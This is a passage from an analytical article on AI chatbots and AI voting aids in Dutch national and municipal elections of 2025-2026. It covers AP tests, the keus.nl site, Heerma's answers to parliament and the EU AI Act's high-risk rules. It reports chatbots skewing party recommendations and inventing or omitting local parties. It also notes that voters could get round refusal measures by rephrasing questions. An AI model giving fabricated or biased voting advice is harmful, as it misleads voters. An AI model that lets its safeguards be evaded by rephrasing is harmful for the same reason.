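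Official evaluations do not settle the matter. Interior minister Rijkaart (2026), in *Evaluatie Tweede Kamerverkiezing 29 oktober 2025*, concluded that the election had gone well, but his praise was for the municipalities, the electoral council and the volunteers who organised it. An election can be well organised even if voters were poorly informed beforehand. NKO found that trust in the electoral process was lower than in 2023 and back at its 2021 level. That fall could have many causes, and no evidence links it to chatbots.

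"Affects the integrity of elections" is therefore a fair statement about risk, but too strong as a statement about what happened in October 2025. Verdier also said that people should not use chatbots for voting advice because nobody can properly see or check how they work, which is an objection that does not depend on any effect on votes. It would remain even if a later model scored as well as StemWijzer, though it would then carry less weight. Most people accept advice from a friend without being able to audit it, but the lack of scrutiny matters more with a chatbot because it can advise millions of voters at once.

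### Should chatbots refuse?

Van der Burgt wants chatbots to say they are not allowed to give voting advice, as they do with some questions about mental health or home-made weapons. The comparison with weapons is awkward because a weapon can kill people, whereas recommending a party is legal and newspapers do it openly. Mental health is a discouraging precedent too, because the apps in the AP's own February test rarely referred people to help. A better argument for refusal is that voters lose very little, since free voting aids exist and a chatbot can link to them.

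Refusal is also difficult to carry out. Providers had said earlier that they were taking measures to stop chatbots from giving voting advice, but these often failed, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote in February 2026. A voter who cannot ask "who should I vote for?" can ask which party fits a list of opinions, or which party a person like her usually supports. A filter broad enough to catch every such question would also block ordinary questions about politics. (The AP's report was partly why interior minister Heerma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Heerma*, had started talks with the companies.)

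Several researchers prefer chatbots that explain the parties without choosing one. Michel Schimpf and his team launched Wahl.Chat before the German election of February 2025. A user can ask where a party stands on climate change, and the bot looks for the answer in the party manifestos. If a manifesto does not cover the point, the bot has to tell the user. The team instructed it to attribute claims to the party instead of stating them as facts. They also added a function that checks claims against the internet, which is useful because parties also write manifestos to win votes. Schimpf does not promise neutrality. He told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the bot still works with probabilities and that a determined user can push it in a biased direction.

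Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped to develop a more restricted chatbot for Dutch elections. It explains the statements in a voting aid and the difficult terms in them, using answers that researchers wrote in advance. Because the answers are fixed, it can't invent a party position or answer a question the researchers did not foresee. Tilburg's *Hi voter, I can assist you in filling out this Voting Advice* (2024) describes two experiments with a chatbot of this type. Participants found a voting aid more useful with the chatbot than without it, and gave fewer no-opinion answers when they had it. The second experiment, with 150 people from a more varied group, had similar results. Fewer no-opinion answers give the voting aid more information for matching people with parties, but the experiments don't show that people end up with a party that suits them better.

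Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, points to the same weakness in ordinary voting aids. The German Wahl-O-Mat has 38 statements, and someone who does not understand ten of them may click at random. A chatbot can explain the terms as they come up. In his research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy the chatbot and feel better informed after using it. Zhu rejects the use that worried Verdier. He calls asking ChatGPT for the best party shortly before voting "a hard no". He wants people to ask for information about parties instead of a recommendation, but he is not confident that the current ChatGPT is suitable even for that.

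These researchers and the AP disagree less than it seems. The AP's press release accepted that chatbots can make election information more accessible, and none of the three researchers defends a general chatbot that picks a party. General chatbots should probably decline to recommend a party, refer the user to a voting aid, and continue to answer questions about policies with a source for each claim. Explanations can be skewed too, for instance if a chatbot describes large parties accurately and small ones vaguely. The AP tested only recommendations, so its figures do not measure how serious that problem is.

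### Tests since October 2025

The companies have replaced the models that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) tested, but by the end of 2025 there was little reason to count on newer ones giving better voting advice. In its sixth RAN, the AP noted that new models scored higher on standard tests of ability but showed no consistent progress on hallucination, the confident presentation of false information. Some hallucinated less than their predecessors and others more. A model can therefore be much better at science questions and still misstate the SGP's positions.

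University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) presents an analysis by researchers affiliated with CAISA, the Danish national centre for AI in society, which found that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when users ask whom to vote for. These researchers also consider chatbots unsuitable for election advice. Denmark has a different set of parties, so the finding makes it less likely that the Dutch skew was specific to StemWijzer, Kieskompas or Dutch parties. It does not show that the skew is as large in Denmark, or that every model has it.

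## AI voting aids in the municipal elections of March 2026

The AP's October test covered general-purpose chatbots that some voters asked for advice. Before the municipal elections of 18 March 2026, websites appeared that used a language model solely to match voters with parties. In mid-February, local media reported that such AI voting aids were misleading people in the municipalities of Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen.

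Established voting aids take a lot of work to prepare for local elections, because every municipality has its own parties and issues. According to Particle News' *Digital voter guides go live in 258 Dutch municipalities*, 340 of the country's 342 municipalities were due to vote, and the makers adapted each questionnaire in consultation with local journalists and parties. Some councils, including Renswoude and Bunschoten, relied on debates or local media instead of a voting aid. A language model can produce a questionnaire for any town at almost no cost, but only without that local research.

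### keus.nl and its errors

Most of the reports concerned one site, keus.nl. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), a briefing note for the interior minister, summarised complaints in the press that the AI voting aids asked about subjects a municipal council does not decide and showed parties that do not exist. The regional broadcaster RTV Utrecht reported that one aid had recommended parties that were not standing.

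A site like this sends text to an existing AI model over the internet and shows the visitor the reply, so its maker does not train a model. The text usually combines a fixed instruction, such as "match this voter with the parties in Gouda", with the visitor's answers. Interior minister Heerma (2026) told parliament that keus.nl ran on Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic.

Unlike StemWijzer, an AI voting aid may have no record of a party's position outside the model's weights, unless the maker has added the manifestos. The training data includes plenty of text about large national parties, but perhaps none about a local party whose manifesto came out a few weeks earlier. The model still generates a likely answer. Many Dutch towns have a party called Gemeentebelangen ("municipal interests"), so the model can plausibly produce that name even for a town that has no such party.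 The misplaced subjects probably have a similar cause, since most writing about Dutch politics covers national issues.

Heerma wrote that the answers remain unreliable even with very strict instructions. Instructing a model to name only parties on the ballot makes it more likely to try, but does not give it the list of those parties. The maker can supply the official lists of candidates and use a few lines of ordinary code to delete any party that is not on them. Recommending non-existent parties was therefore avoidable, and Heerma was too sweeping on this point. He was right about the harder part of the task, because no simple check can establish whether a model has interpreted a manifesto correctly or weighed different voters' answers in the same way.

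Parties in Gouda and politicians in Leiden protested, and both the AP and the VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, strongly advised against using AI voting aids. The maker of keus.nl then took the site offline without being ordered to. According to the ministry's note, the site carried a message describing it as an interesting experiment with AI that still had too many flaws. It is unknown how many people had used it. When asked, Heerma referred parliament to the websites themselves and added that keus.nl was no longer online.

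### The AP's second test

By then the AP had tested chatbots again, this time for the municipal elections. Heerma was due to receive the results during a visit to the AP on 12 March. That afternoon, NL Times ran a headline in its *voting aid* section saying the AP had warned that AI chatbots ignore local parties.

Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth* reports that the AP tested five chatbots, the four from October and Claude, and that less than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party. Beeble sells encrypted email and is not the best source on Dutch elections, but its figure is consistent with the headline. This failure is more basic than the one in October, because local parties often win a large share of the vote in municipal elections, and a chatbot that leaves them out cannot give many voters the right answer.

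A model's lack of information about a town may well explain both why a general chatbot omits local parties and why a voting aid invents them. The model defaults to the national parties, but it may invent local ones if a website instructs it to name some.

### Heerma's answers of 13 March

On 20 February, Bikker (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)*, put thirteen questions to the minister about the reports from the three municipalities. Heerma answered them on 13 March, five days before the vote. He shared her concern, but at that point he could offer voters only warnings and advice. The electoral council had used its newsletter to ask municipalities to tell residents about the risks. Heerma advised voters to follow debates, read manifestos and talk to other people as well, and told parties that found mistakes in a voting aid to contact its maker themselves.

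One reason for this restraint was that the government regards voting aids as part of the public debate around elections, in which it has to be neutral. It had therefore never taken a role in them or tried to influence them. This tradition has a sound basis, because ministers belong to parties that the voting aids rank. It concerns content more than money, since the state subsidises ProDemos, which makes StemWijzer. Heerma said he was now investigating whether the government could and should help safeguard the reliability, clarity and transparency of voting aids, and promised to report back in his evaluation of the elections.

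The other reason was a lack of powers. Bikker had asked who was responsible for enforcement in the Netherlands, and Heerma replied that no Dutch body had the authority to act against AI voting aids that failed to provide reliable, transparent and understandable information. His officials had written in their note that the ministry had no instruments to ban or regulate such aids. When Bikker asked whether he could hold the makers liable, Heerma referred her to an earlier answer, which did not mention liability.

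In a letter of 4 March, the minister of the interior reported that his ministry had spoken to Anthropic and OpenAI about their responsibility for protecting public debate and elections (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). Of the four companies whose chatbots the AP had tested in October, he named only OpenAI in connection with these talks. The ministry had met Google separately about the risks of large online platforms. Google confirmed an existing agreement that its search engine would refer people to the government's election website, elkestemtelt.nl, but the agreement does not affect what Gemini tells someone who asks which party to vote for.

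### The evaluation, and what the companies did

The promised evaluation followed on 2 July, in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026). Heerma concluded that the municipal elections had been fair, transparent and verifiable. In the letter's one paragraph on AI voting advice, he wrote that more clarity was needed about the government's role. He was therefore investigating how to anchor democratic values more firmly in AI applications, with the help of experts and organisations such as the AP. He treated his March promise to Bikker, to tell parliament more about his investigation, as fulfilled, although the investigation was still under way.

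The same paragraph states that voters used AI voting aids more in the run-up to the elections, but its footnote cites the AP's press release of October 2025, which cannot show what voters did in March 2026. The evaluation gives no figures on the use of keus.nl or any other AI voting aid, and does not examine whether one affected a result. Nobody has measured such an effect, though it is easier to imagine in a small municipality, where a few dozen votes can decide a council seat, than in a national election.

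None of these letters reports that a company changed how its chatbot handles voting questions. On 1 June the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat and Heerma told parliament in a joint letter that the talks with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing, but mentioned no commitments. The companies may have made changes without announcing them, since they update their products often. The only confirmed response was the withdrawal of keus.nl.

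### Is voting advice high-risk under the AI Act?

The AP wanted AI systems that give voting advice to have to meet the AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems, for example to ensure that they are accurate and consistent, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt chatbots geven vertekend stemadvies*, a reprint of the October press release. Whether the Act already requires this depends on its wording.

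The Act's high-risk list includes AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or "the voting behaviour of natural persons in the exercise of their vote". It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as campaign-planning software. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", which a supervisor has to establish from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The Act does not define "influencing". An explanatory recital before the articles mentions the risk of "undue external interference" with the right to vote. This suggests lawmakers were more concerned about manipulation than well-meant advice, but the word "undue" does not appear in the list.

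An AI voting aid such as keus.nl is probably high-risk under the AI Act. It ranks parties for people who are about to vote, which would be pointless if the ranking never affected anyone's choice. Its maker could argue that it only informs voters, as the AP says of StemWijzer, but that defence is weak. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work, but not systems that profile people. Deriving a party preference from an identifiable person's political opinions looks very much like profiling.

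Under the Act, the maker of the site would become the AI system's provider by giving a general system a new, high-risk purpose. The maker would then have to manage the risks, test accuracy and keep technical documentation, and an amateur would probably give up at that point. StemWijzer reaches far more voters but has none of these duties, because its calculation follows only rules written by people, which the Act does not count as AI. The difference is defensible, since anyone can check StemWijzer's arithmetic. The high-risk requirements will not yet apply at the next elections, for the provinces and water boards on 17 March 2027.

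The German chatbot Wahl.Chat has a better case for staying off the high-risk list because it only explains manifestos and does not pick a party. Voters use its answers to make up their minds, so it does influence them in a broad sense, but by that standard an AI summary of election news would be high-risk too. A narrower reading of influence is more sensible here, though it would no longer be convincing if the chatbot began to rank the parties for each user, whatever its makers called the result.

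ChatGPT can give the same recommendation as keus.nl in reply to the same list of opinions, but OpenAI offers it for general use, including writing and programming, and not specifically for choosing a party. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take into account unintended uses that it calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This duty applies only if a system is already high-risk, and foreseeable misuse does not by itself make it so.

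Supporters of the AP's position can reply that a chatbot made for every task is also made for giving voting advice. Companies know that people ask for such advice, and a chatbot that responds with a top three is answering questions, as its maker built it to do. Under another recital, general-purpose AI systems can themselves be used as high-risk systems. The alternative would also have the odd result that the amateur behind keus.nl carries the full burden while a company whose chatbot gives the same advice to many more people carries none. A company could even protect itself by stating in its terms that the chatbot is not for voting advice, while still letting it give that advice.

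But if foreseeable use were enough, a general chatbot would be high-risk in several areas, because people also use it to assess job applicants and mark schoolwork, which are both on the list. Nearly every general chatbot would then have to meet requirements that lawmakers wrote for specific uses. The Act has separate rules for the large models behind these products. Heerma referred to them in March, when he wrote that providers of language models must prevent bias and limit systemic risks under the supervision of the European AI Office. Those rules set no standard of accuracy for voting advice, so they do not solve the problem that the AP had found.

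The case against the AP's claim is stronger under the current Act, because the definition of intended purpose starts from what the provider intends. Heerma seems to have read the Act similarly. After describing the high-risk category, he wrote that national law did not yet offer enough means to regulate the use of "other" AI chatbots as voting aids, and that he was relying on dialogue with the companies and on making voters aware of the problem. The AP's claim is therefore more persuasive as a proposal for what the law should require of general chatbots than as a description of current law. A chatbot could still fall into the high-risk category if its company promoted it as a help in choosing a party, since advertising counts as evidence of intended purpose.
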